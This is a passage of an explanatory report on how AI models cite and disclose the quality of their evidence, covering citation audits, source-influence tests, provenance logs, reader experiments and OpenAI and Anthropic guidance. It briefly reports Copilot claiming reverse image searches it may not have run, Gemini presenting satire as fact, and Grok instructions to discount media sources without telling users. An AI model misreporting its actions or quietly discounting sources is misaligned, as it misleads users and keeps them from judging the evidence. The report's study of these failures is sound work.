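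Another AI model judged whether each real paper supported the claim it was cited for. It found that 37.4% did, 46.7% partly did and 15.9% did not. A second AI model, from a different company, found that 10.6% did not. Both models read only titles and abstracts, but reading the full text of 149 papers gave a similar rate of unsupported claims, 16.1%. The true rate is uncertain because people without medical training flagged fewer citations than the AI models did, and no experts have yet checked the results.

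*SourceCheckup* (2025) tested whether the sources models cite support their medical answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model used retrieval.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models' reports on general research questions. Software matched each sentence to its citation and fetched the cited page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows five of the models.

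| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The scoring rules probably make the results in the last column look worse than they are. A citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, though it may have applied only to the last one. The judge also had to mark a claim as unsupported when in doubt.

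As the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a long list of working links is poor evidence that a report is well supported. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

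In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of four assistants. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including claims that the cited source didn't support and answers with no source at all. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot.

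One of Gemini's answers shows how citations can fail to lead readers to the source of a claim. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. The Radio France segment was satire, which Gemini presented as fact. Gemini took another claim from a Wikipedia page that attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited an article behind a paywall, so a reader could follow every citation and still not learn who had made the claim.

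### Which failures have become rarer?

The BBC ran a similar test about six months earlier, so its own results from the two tests can be roughly compared. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237). Answers without a direct link fell from 25 to 1. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, but Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The assistants declined to answer only once, down from 13 times, which isn't clearly an improvement because a quarter of the answers still had significant accuracy problems.

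Invented sources also seem to be less common in the newest audits, although the audits differ too much to establish a trend. *BizSage* (2026), a paper by the makers of a business research system, reports no invented works among that system's 894 citations, compared with five from one rival system and two from another. But about 40% of the real citations from one of the rivals came from unrelated fields. Developers have largely learned to prevent invented sources, which are the easiest citation failure for software to detect, but citations that don't support their claims remain common.

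### Did the source shape the answer?

A citation is faithful if the model used the cited source to produce its answer, rather than attaching it afterwards. A model that learned the capital of France in training will answer "Paris" whether or not it receives a page about France. If it cites the page, the page supports the answer but may not have affected it. This matters more for a drug dose, because a reader who sees a link to the current leaflet will assume that the dose came from the leaflet and that the answer would change if the leaflet did.

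One way to check a model's report about its evidence is to alter the source. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) first asked models questions without any passage and recorded their answers from memory. They then supplied either a passage that supported the remembered answer or a slightly edited copy that supported a different one. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, responded to 113 questions as the passage varied.

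| Passage supplied | Gave the remembered answer | Gave the alternative answer | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Contradicts memory | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| Contradicts memory, reworded | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
| Contradicts memory, words shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated, matched for length | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Supports both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |

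The answers looked perfectly grounded when the passage agreed with the model's memory, but the model kept its remembered answer about a third of the time when the passage was edited to contradict it. Unrelated passages rarely produced the alternative answer, so the content of the edited passages mattered, not just the presence of extra text. On another set of questions, the same model followed the contradictory passage in 734 of 779 cases (94%). A developer therefore can't assume that reliance measured on one kind of question will be the same on others.

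The test also can't establish where an ordinary answer came from. If changing "Paris" to "Rome" in the passage changes the model's answer to "Rome", the passage can influence the answer. But the original answer, "Paris", may still have come from the model's memory, since the passage and its memory agreed.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Yu and colleagues measured how much this activity differed between reading the contradictory passage and reading the agreeing one, and used the difference to predict which answer the model would choose. Given one question where Llama followed the passage and one where it didn't, this measure ranked the two correctly 96% of the time. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two answers did better, at 99%, so the internal measure added little for that purpose. Both measures also require a specially written contradictory passage,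 which doesn't exist for an ordinary question.

Changing the internal activity gave stronger evidence. When the researchers shifted it in one direction, Llama switched from its remembered answer to the passage's answer on 24 of 110 questions, although the prompt stayed the same. An equally large shift that didn't follow this direction changed none of the answers. This suggests the model has an internal preference between memory and passage that developers could adjust, but it still doesn't show where an answer came from when the two agree.

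The other common test is to remove a source and run the model again. *ProvenAI* does this with each of ten retrieved documents in turn and scores how much the output changes:

$$\text{influence} = 0.8 \times \text{change in wording} + 0.2 \times \text{change in citations}$$

The system scores each change from 0, when the two versions are the same, to 1, when they have nothing in common. It labels a cited document "used" if the score is high and "hallucinated citation" if the score is low. It also labels uncited documents as influential or not.

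In the paper's worked example, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the right two articles. The removal test labeled one of them "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation", and classified seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

The scores are only weak evidence of a large gap between citation and influence. The cutoff is normally the median score for the question, so at least half the documents count as influential by design. The average score was 0.97 and no score can exceed 1, so even the lowest of the ten must have been around 0.7 or higher. By this measure, removing almost any document changed most of the answer. The measure can't distinguish a new answer from a rephrased one, since "Yes" and "Both were American" can mean the same thing but share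 no words. Comparing meanings would help, as would checking how much the wording changes when the same documents appear in a different order.

Removing documents also takes a lot of computation. With ten documents, each question needs eleven runs, so the paper's full test of 7,405 questions did not include this step. The test did show that good citations don't guarantee correct answers. The average score for citing the right articles was 71.6%, but only 53.5% of the answers matched the expected one.

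If one page copies a fact from another, removing either page leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to have influenced it. A tester can catch this by removing both pages together. ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes many random combinations of passages and estimates from the results how much each passage contributed.

### Is the stated quality right?

A cited source can exist and support the claim but still be bad evidence. In the EBU and BBC study, Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The claim would have been fine if the reply had mentioned the article's date.

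To check a report about quality, the tester has to know the true quality of the evidence. In a matched-pair test, the tester knows it because they change one feature of the evidence themselves, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the answer and the disclosure change. For example, the tester could take 100 clear photographs, make a degraded copy of each, and ask the same question about both. If the model flags 80 of the degraded copies and 30 of the originals, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 30%.

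Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because a model can catch every degraded picture by flagging all pictures, or avoid false alarms by flagging none. The last column of the table applies both rates to users' photographs, assuming that 20% of them are degraded.

| Model | Degraded pictures flagged | Clean twins flagged | Flags that are correct in use |
|---|---|---|---|
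| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| The example above | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| A more selective model | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | No flags |

The selective model misses twice as many bad pictures as the model in the example, but three out of four of its warnings are right. Which model is better depends on how serious a missed defect is and how easily the user can take another photograph.

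The two totals also don't show how the model handled each pair. It should flag only the degraded copy, and with 80 and 30 flags, it could have done this in anywhere from 50 to 70 pairs. If it did so in only 50, it flagged both pictures in 30 pairs and neither in 20, so something other than the damage was probably triggering many of its warnings. A tester should therefore report the results by pair as well as the totals. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for the catches and 9 for the false alarms.

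The same method works for text, using the kinds of altered documents a developer could use in training. Changing only one feature is harder in text, because a page with a new date may still mention last month's election, and a news summary is usually shorter than the report it replaces. The reworded, shuffled and unrelated passages used by Yu and colleagues are a good example of how to rule out such side effects.

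A tester must also decide whether the disclosure identifies the right problem. "The image may be unclear" shouldn't get credit if the real problem is that the label is out of date. Jeong's method could make this scoring more consistent. For each question, an AI model wrote a checklist in advance, which could include uncertainties that a good answer must mention. For a question about whether drugs that target the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease, an answer had to mention that no such drug had entered an Alzheimer's trial. When AI judges used these checklists instead of general impressions, the correlation between their scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The judges could still share the same mistakes, so people need to check a sample of the scores.

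A matched-pair test measures how often a system's disclosures are right, but it can't verify the disclosure in a particular reply, because there is no clean version of the user's photograph to compare it with.

### Facts learned in training

Knowledge that a model absorbed in training is the hardest to trace. The prompt contains no document to remove, and removing one from the training data would mean training the model again. Many documents may also have contributed to the model's knowledge of a single fact.

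Yu and colleagues tried the easier task of telling from a model's internal activity whether a text had been in its training data at all. They used 500 texts from the training data of the open model OLMo 2 and 500 from outside it. Their measure ranked a training text above an outside text 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment could reliably detect only a rate of about 57% or more, so a weak trace of training may still exist. Results for five models from Pythia, another open family, were also close to chance.

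A more direct approach is to search the training data for the model's words. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It works for the institute's OLMo models because their training data is public. Most commercial developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't build the same tool for their models.

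A match proves that the words were in the model's training data. It can also expose a weak source, such as when a confident medical claim appears only in an old forum post. But it doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that document, since the model might have produced the same sentence without it. Common phrases match thousands of documents that had nothing to do with the answer. The tool also misses paraphrases, so a fact with no match may still have come from the training data.

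If someone asks a model where it learned something, the model can offer only a plausible guess. It is more defensible for the model to report that the answer came from training and that the original source is unknown. The claim that the answer came from training still needs to be checked, because the model may have had a relevant page in its input. The software around the model can check this.

### A log kept by the software

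The program that runs searches and fetches pages can record what it did. A useful log would contain the search terms, the address of each page, the time of retrieval, the text the program passed to the model, and a copy of the page in case someone edits it later. The model doesn't write these entries, so it can't invent them. When Copilot reported running three reverse image searches on the Myanmar photograph, a log of its tool calls would have shown whether it had run any.

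*ProvenAI* logs each request for a document, what came back, and a fixed identifier for every item, so that someone can replay the sequence later. Anthropic's Citations API links each citation to an exact position in the source document, which developers can use to show readers the original passage instead of the model's description of it.

Some of the records a system saves are more reliable than others. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), people check sentences from research reports against a plan, short research notes and a numbered list of web addresses that the system verified. This can reveal where an error entered. If a note is right and the report is wrong, the mistake happened during the writing. But one of the system's own agents wrote the notes, and the checkers don't open the web pages, so a sentence passes if it repeats a note that misdescribes a page.

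The next table shows how far a complete log can confirm what a model might write about its evidence.

| The model's statement | What the log can confirm |
|---|---|
| "I found this page today." | The address and the time of retrieval |
| "The page reports a 10% rise." | Whether those words are in the saved copy |
| "The article dates from 2013." | The date printed on the page, which may be wrong |
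| "I relied mainly on this report." | Only that the model received the report |
| "Three independent sources agree." | That there were three pages, and whether they share text |
| "I know this from training." | Whether the model also received a page on the subject |

A log begins when the software fetches a page, so it doesn't record how the page's author got the information. Whoever controls the log could also alter it, but a digital signature like those on Content Credentials would make later changes detectable.

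The developer doesn't have to rely on the model's account of facts that a log covers. The software can print the source's address, publication date and retrieval time beside the claim, and add a notice whenever the model answered without retrieving anything.

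## How do readers respond to disclosures about evidence?

Readers trust a claim less when a label rates its evidence as weak, and they treat a claim with no label almost as if its evidence were strong. It is less clear whether disclosures help people make better decisions, because most experiments measured trust, and the few that measured accuracy had mixed results. The most careful experiments on labels tested public health messages during the COVID-19 pandemic, not chatbot answers.

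### Labels on public health evidence

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment in which 949 US adults saw an infographic about wearing eye protection against COVID-19. The infographic put the chance of infection or transmission at 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. About half the participants saw a line rating the quality of the evidence as "high", and the rest saw "low". The "low" group rated the information as less trustworthy (4.11 against 4.74 on a seven-point scale) and eye protection as less effective (4.16 against 4.64). They were also less inclined to wear it (3.47 against 3.85).

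A second experiment, with 1,191 people, added a group that saw no label.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | "Low" label | No label | "High" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear it | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

The "low" group's ratings of trust and effectiveness differed significantly from those of the "high" and unlabeled groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people without a label responded as if the evidence were high quality. This slightly overstates the result, since the unlabeled group's averages were about two-thirds of the way from the "low" group's to the "high" group's. But the infographic came from the medical journal *The Lancet*, and the original rated the evidence on eye protection as low, so people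 who saw no label were too trusting.

The effects were small. People who saw the "low" label trusted the information a quarter of a standard deviation less than people who saw no label. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the unlabeled group would trust the information more than a random person from the "low" group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

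Weak evidence deserves less trust, so a fall in trust is not a harm in itself. But people may also give up a precaution that works. The label significantly reduced people's intention to wear eye protection in the first experiment but not in the second, and neither experiment measured what people later did.

### Unknown quality is treated as low quality

*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies that the same team ran earlier in 2020 with 6,489 people in the UK. Everyone read an estimate of how many of every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence behind the estimate was high, low, or uncertain ("could be high or could be low").

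Here too, a "high" label made little difference compared with no label. A "low" label reduced trust, and so did "uncertain" in the second study, by about a third of a standard deviation. The third study compared "low" and "uncertain" directly, and people responded to them similarly. Both labels also made people less willing to base decisions on the figure.

The Admiralty code distinguishes unknown sources from bad ones, but ordinary readers may not. This is a problem for AI systems that report when they couldn't check something. If a chatbot writes "I could not establish where this figure comes from", many readers will probably discount the figure as though the chatbot had found a flaw in it.

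Giving readers a reason for the evidence rating, such as a lack of data or disagreement between experts, made little difference. But readers couldn't fix either of those problems. A reason can help when the reader can act on it, as when someone warned about glare in a photograph takes another one. Measuring trust would not capture that benefit.

### Ranges and vague warnings

Most research on uncertainty concerns uncertainty about a number rather than the evidence behind it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment text, the number of people out of work was 1,484,000. One group saw only that figure, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some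 uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 out of 7 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The verbal statement also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, while the range did not. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a later pair of studies, also found that an unquantified warning reduced trust more than a range did.

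This doesn't necessarily mean readers prefer numbers to words. The range shows the unemployment figure is accurate to within about 5%, which is reassuring. The verbal statement sets no limit on the error, so a reader could reasonably imagine a much larger one. A vague caveat such as "the image may be unclear" also sets no limit.

The way the error was written also affected readers' trust. In another of the experiments, a fall in unemployment of 116,000 came with the same margin in two forms. "Range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust, but "±99,000" did. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, and people who read it saw the figure as no more uncertain than people who didn't.

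Two results suggest that disclosing uncertainty need not drive readers away. People's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty in them. And when van der Bles and colleagues added a range to the unemployment rate in a live BBC News article, the 1,531 participating readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. Those readers already had a high opinion of the statisticians, though, and people may not trust a chatbot as much to begin with.

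### Citations that nobody opens

Citations are the most common disclosure in AI answers, and they can raise readers' trust even when they don't lead to a useful source. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 Americans rated answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links increased their trust in AI answers and their willingness to share them, and the increase was the same when the links were broken, invalid or invented.

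In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and for some people the citations were random links from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

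The citations appeared as bare numbers, and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over a number. They did this for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or just under 10%. Otherwise, they couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer with no citations (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10, a difference that chance could explain). So random citations seem to make an answer more credible only when people don't check them.

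Checking an AI answer's sources takes effort, and more convenient answers are harder to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin compared seven systems, from search engines that quote their sources to language models that combine them freely. As the answers moved away from quotation, people found them up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, and people took up to three times as long to check a citation.

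People look at evidence far more often when they can open it in the same window. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people opened links in only 10 to 28% of cases in earlier studies. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims and could open two evidence documents for each claim in the same window. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The participants were paid and their task was to check claims, so ordinary users would probably open fewer.

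### Judging evidence when the source has no name

Warren and colleagues removed source names so that familiar ones wouldn't influence participants, and told them to assume that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Many still wanted to know where the evidence came from. Some tried to guess the source from the format, the language and, most often, whether the text contained statistics. One participant wrote of siding with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed whether any source was respectable.

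Readers who don't know where a claim came from may therefore invent a poor substitute for that information. A made-up percentage is as easy to write as a real one. These comments come from open-ended answers, so they show that some people reason this way but not how many.

### Do readers make better decisions?

Raising or lowering readers' trust is useful only if their trust matches the quality of the answer. The ideal disclosure would lead them to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

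The wording of an answer can affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warns that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, which can lead people to rely too heavily on wrong answers. Hedging could prevent this if models do it mainly when they are wrong, but if they hedge at random, people may reject correct answers.

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that measured both reliance and accuracy on medical questions. First-person hedges like the one in the title made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

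More elaborate displays have done less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that got four of them right. They could follow the model's links or search the web. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. The others saw it as a single percentage for the whole answer, as shading on individual words, or as a diagram with a percentage for each argument for or against the answer.

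| Display | Correct final answers | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 66% | 67% | 4.25 |
| One percentage for the answer | 62% | 66% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of the arguments | 65% | 67% | 3.96 |
| Shading on words | 65% | 73% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The shading made people agree with the model more often. The diagram made people less sure of their own answers but also less likely to check, clicking on links an estimated 32% of the time, compared with 56% for the group with no display. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

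These displays reported the model's confidence, which was often high even when the model was wrong. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the confidence displays a developer could easily build, but it provides little evidence about the effects of accurate ones. The displays also didn't identify what was wrong with the evidence. Still, the diagram suggests that a detailed disclosure meant to encourage checking can replace it instead.

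Sources helped readers more than explanations did in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 308 people answered difficult factual questions using AI responses that were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

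People in the fact-checking experiment could use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Warren and colleagues credit the evidence for this difference. It may well have helped, but there was no comparison group without access to it. Adding a written explanation, including one designed to explain the system's uncertainty, did not significantly change how often people used correct or incorrect verdicts.

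These experiments suggest that a disclosure helps most when it gives people something to check the answer against. But the sources in the successful experiment were real and mostly relevant. Current systems often give links that work but don't support the claim, and these could increase readers' trust without protecting them from wrong answers.

### What users question in real conversations

People in an experiment know that someone is watching how they treat the answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) instead examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations, recorded between 2023 and 2025. In about three-quarters of the exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those cases and carried on without doing either in the rest.

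The figure covers only what users typed, so someone who opened a link, searched elsewhere and was satisfied counts as having accepted the answer, and someone who gave up and left isn't counted. A language model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it marked as questioning the answer, but nobody measured how many it missed.

Users questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a technical problem or a search for information were more than twice as likely to be in that tenth as those that began with a writing task. This may be because people notice a wrong answer immediately when code doesn't run, but errors in a polished paragraph can be harder to spot.

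Users responded only slightly differently when an answer expressed uncertainty. Their odds of asking for support instead of carrying on were 10% higher, and their odds of disputing the answer were 4% higher. In technical conversations, they were more likely to ask for support after an uncertain answer but less likely to dispute it, perhaps because the answer already included a warning that it might be wrong. These are correlations, and models may express uncertainty mainly when users would have doubted the answer anyway.

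The answers gave users little to check. About 32% of them appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. A model can easily write "research shows" without identifying the research for the reader. A small manual check suggests that a third of the appeals were false matches, which would still leave about 16 answers with an appeal for every one with an address. The saved records also omit some links that users saw on screen, so the real gap was smaller.

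### Do people stop reading frequent warnings?

Every major chatbot displays a standing notice that it can make mistakes, but Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people still accept wrong answers. People may have learned to ignore the notice, or they may read it and find it useless because it is the same for every answer. Many participants in that experiment did check the model's answers, and some explained that a chatbot had misled them before.

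Better evidence comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about risky prescriptions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Overriding a warning can be the right decision, so the figures don't prove that doctors had stopped reading the warnings.

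In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause of alert fatigue. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and acceptance also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose. But newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time. Clinicians seem to have been reacting to the number of uninformative reminders rather than growing used to reminders in general.

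If chatbot users respond to warnings as clinicians do, a warning shown only on answers that need it could remain effective. In the fact-checking experiment, people used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when it reported high certainty and 47% when it reported low certainty, so they were still paying attention to the reported certainty when it varied. But they saw only eight claims in half an hour, and a chatbot user may see thousands of answers in a year. Chatbot users may also respond differently from clinicians because most lack clinicians' training and legal duties.

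Warnings can also fail by lowering trust in everything near them. Li and Aral tested highlighting that marked low-confidence parts of an AI's answer in orange and high-confidence parts in green. People trusted the answer less when they saw orange, whether or not they also saw green. This suggests that highlighting the strong parts of an answer won't make up for highlighting the weak ones. Nobody saw green alone, so the experiment didn't test how people respond when only high confidence is reported.

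### Does a warning on one claim make the others seem true?

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more willing to share the false headlines without warnings. In one experiment, people who saw no warnings would have considered sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people would have considered sharing 16% of those and 36% of the rest. They apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline and found nothing wrong.

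The effect disappeared when some true headlines carried a "true" stamp. The figure for unmarked false headlines was then about 27%, slightly below where it started. With both stamps in use, an unmarked headline looked unchecked.

In the eye protection experiments, people trusted unlabeled evidence too much even though they had seen no labels on anything else. Removing all the warnings would avoid the implied truth effect but leave readers with this overconfidence.

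Some increase in trust is also justified when a system really does check. Take the more selective model from the matched-pair example, which flags 60% of degraded pictures and 5% of clean ones, and suppose that 20% of users' pictures are degraded. Out of 100 pictures, it leaves 8 degraded ones and 76 clean ones unflagged:

$$P(\text{degraded} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{8}{8+76} \approx 9.5\%$$

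A user who sees no flag should therefore lower their estimate from 20% to about 10%, but not to zero, and should not lower it at all for a defect the system doesn't check for. If the system checks photographs for blur but not web pages for age, a warning about one blurred photograph may lead the user to assume that an old web page is current.

Headlines on a social media feed come from many publishers, and readers may assume a separate fact-checker reviews them. In a chatbot's answer, the same system writes both the claims and the warnings. This could make the effect stronger, because readers may think a system that discloses one weakness has probably disclosed them all. It could also make the effect weaker, if the disclosure makes readers suspicious of the whole answer.

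## When should a model disclose, and how much should it say?

A model should disclose a weakness in its evidence when knowing about it might change what the reader does. OpenAI gives its models roughly this rule, and Anthropic asks for something similar. The rule is easy to apply when a label is unreadable and the model could only guess, but harder when the guess is probably right or when people disagree about whether a source is weak.

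### What OpenAI asks of its models

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. The October 27 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes two examples of degraded input. In one, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should reply that it can't quite make out the label and ask for the drug's name. Guessing that the pill is ibuprofen and replying "I can't answer that" both break the rules. In the other example, a user holds a printed page up to the camera and glare hides the text. The model should mention the glare and ask the user to adjust the page or read it aloud. Replying "I can't see what you're showing me" also breaks the rules, presumably because the user wouldn't know what to fix.

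Neither example covers the harder case of the tablets, where the drug's name is legible and 20 mg is a good guess, but a more general rule does. The model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and it should be more explicit when it is less sure or when a mistake could do more harm.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking isn't enough to decide whether to hedge, because it doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next. Hedging makes a right answer slightly worse and a wrong one less harmful, so the model also needs to estimate how large each effect would be.

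By default, models should express uncertainty in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "if my sources are correct", and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. They should give uncertain quantities as round numbers or a range, such as "100-150 species" rather than "127 species" for Ice Age extinctions.

Most of this guidance concerns uncertainty about the answer. OpenAI's list of causes of uncertainty includes outdated information but has no separate entry for biased, secondhand or copied sources. In one example, a model does disclose provenance when asked for the population of Paraguay. It gives an estimate for January 8, 2025, and explains that the figure is the website Worldometer's elaboration of United Nations data, so the reader can see that it is secondhand. But the figure, "approximately 6,972,807", is far more exact than such an estimate can be, and goes against OpenAI's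 own advice to round.

In another example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The model gives a reason, says "there are reports" of it, and adds that neither company has confirmed it. That is better than stating the reason as fact, but the user can't tell who reported it or whether the reports are independent.

OpenAI made these rules "guidelines", the weakest of the Spec's five levels of instruction. Users and developers can override a guideline without mentioning it, for example through the context of a request. A developer who asks for short, confident product descriptions might unintentionally turn off the warning about blur.

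### Later versions, and whether models comply

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises. On October 29, OpenAI reorganized the whole document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of these is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

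The October version also has new rules on memories and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should distinguish what a user told it from what it inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. For example, if the bank details on a bill have changed, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying.

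Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The pill bottle example from 2025 has the same weakness, because a model could learn from it to speak up when it can't read any of the label without learning what to do when it can read half of it.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six of the models on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

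The prompts contained only text, so they left out the pill bottle and the page with glare. OpenAI tests behavior with images internally, but these published scores don't measure how often its models warn users about a bad photograph. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts don't reflect how often each situation comes up or how much it matters.

### Anthropic's approach, and an instruction not to tell

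In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They ask Claude to be skeptical of unreliable websites, which is a rule about weighing evidence. They also ask it to be calibrated about its confidence and forthright with information a user would want, which are rules about what it tells users. A model could follow the first rule by giving a partisan page less weight without saying so. Whether it should also mention the page depends on how much the user would want to know.

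In one of the constitution's examples, someone who asks Claude to fix a bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. By the same reasoning, someone who asks for the strength of a tablet probably wants to take the right dose, and would want to hear about the glare.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, except where errors are so severe that predictability matters more. They worry that a narrow rule can have broad effects on a model. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about meeting the person's needs. A rule requiring a caveat on every photograph could have the same effect.

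In July 2025 the AI company xAI published instructions for its chatbot Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Under the same instructions, Grok did not need to repeat this to the user. Grok could therefore discount a newspaper's account without the user knowing or having a chance to object. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), so different chatbots may now follow quite different disclosure policies.

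### What an unqualified answer implies

The simplest argument for disclosure is that readers often can't see the evidence, so they depend on the system to report any problem with it. For example, a system may read 30 pages and link to three, or shrink a photograph before the model receives it.

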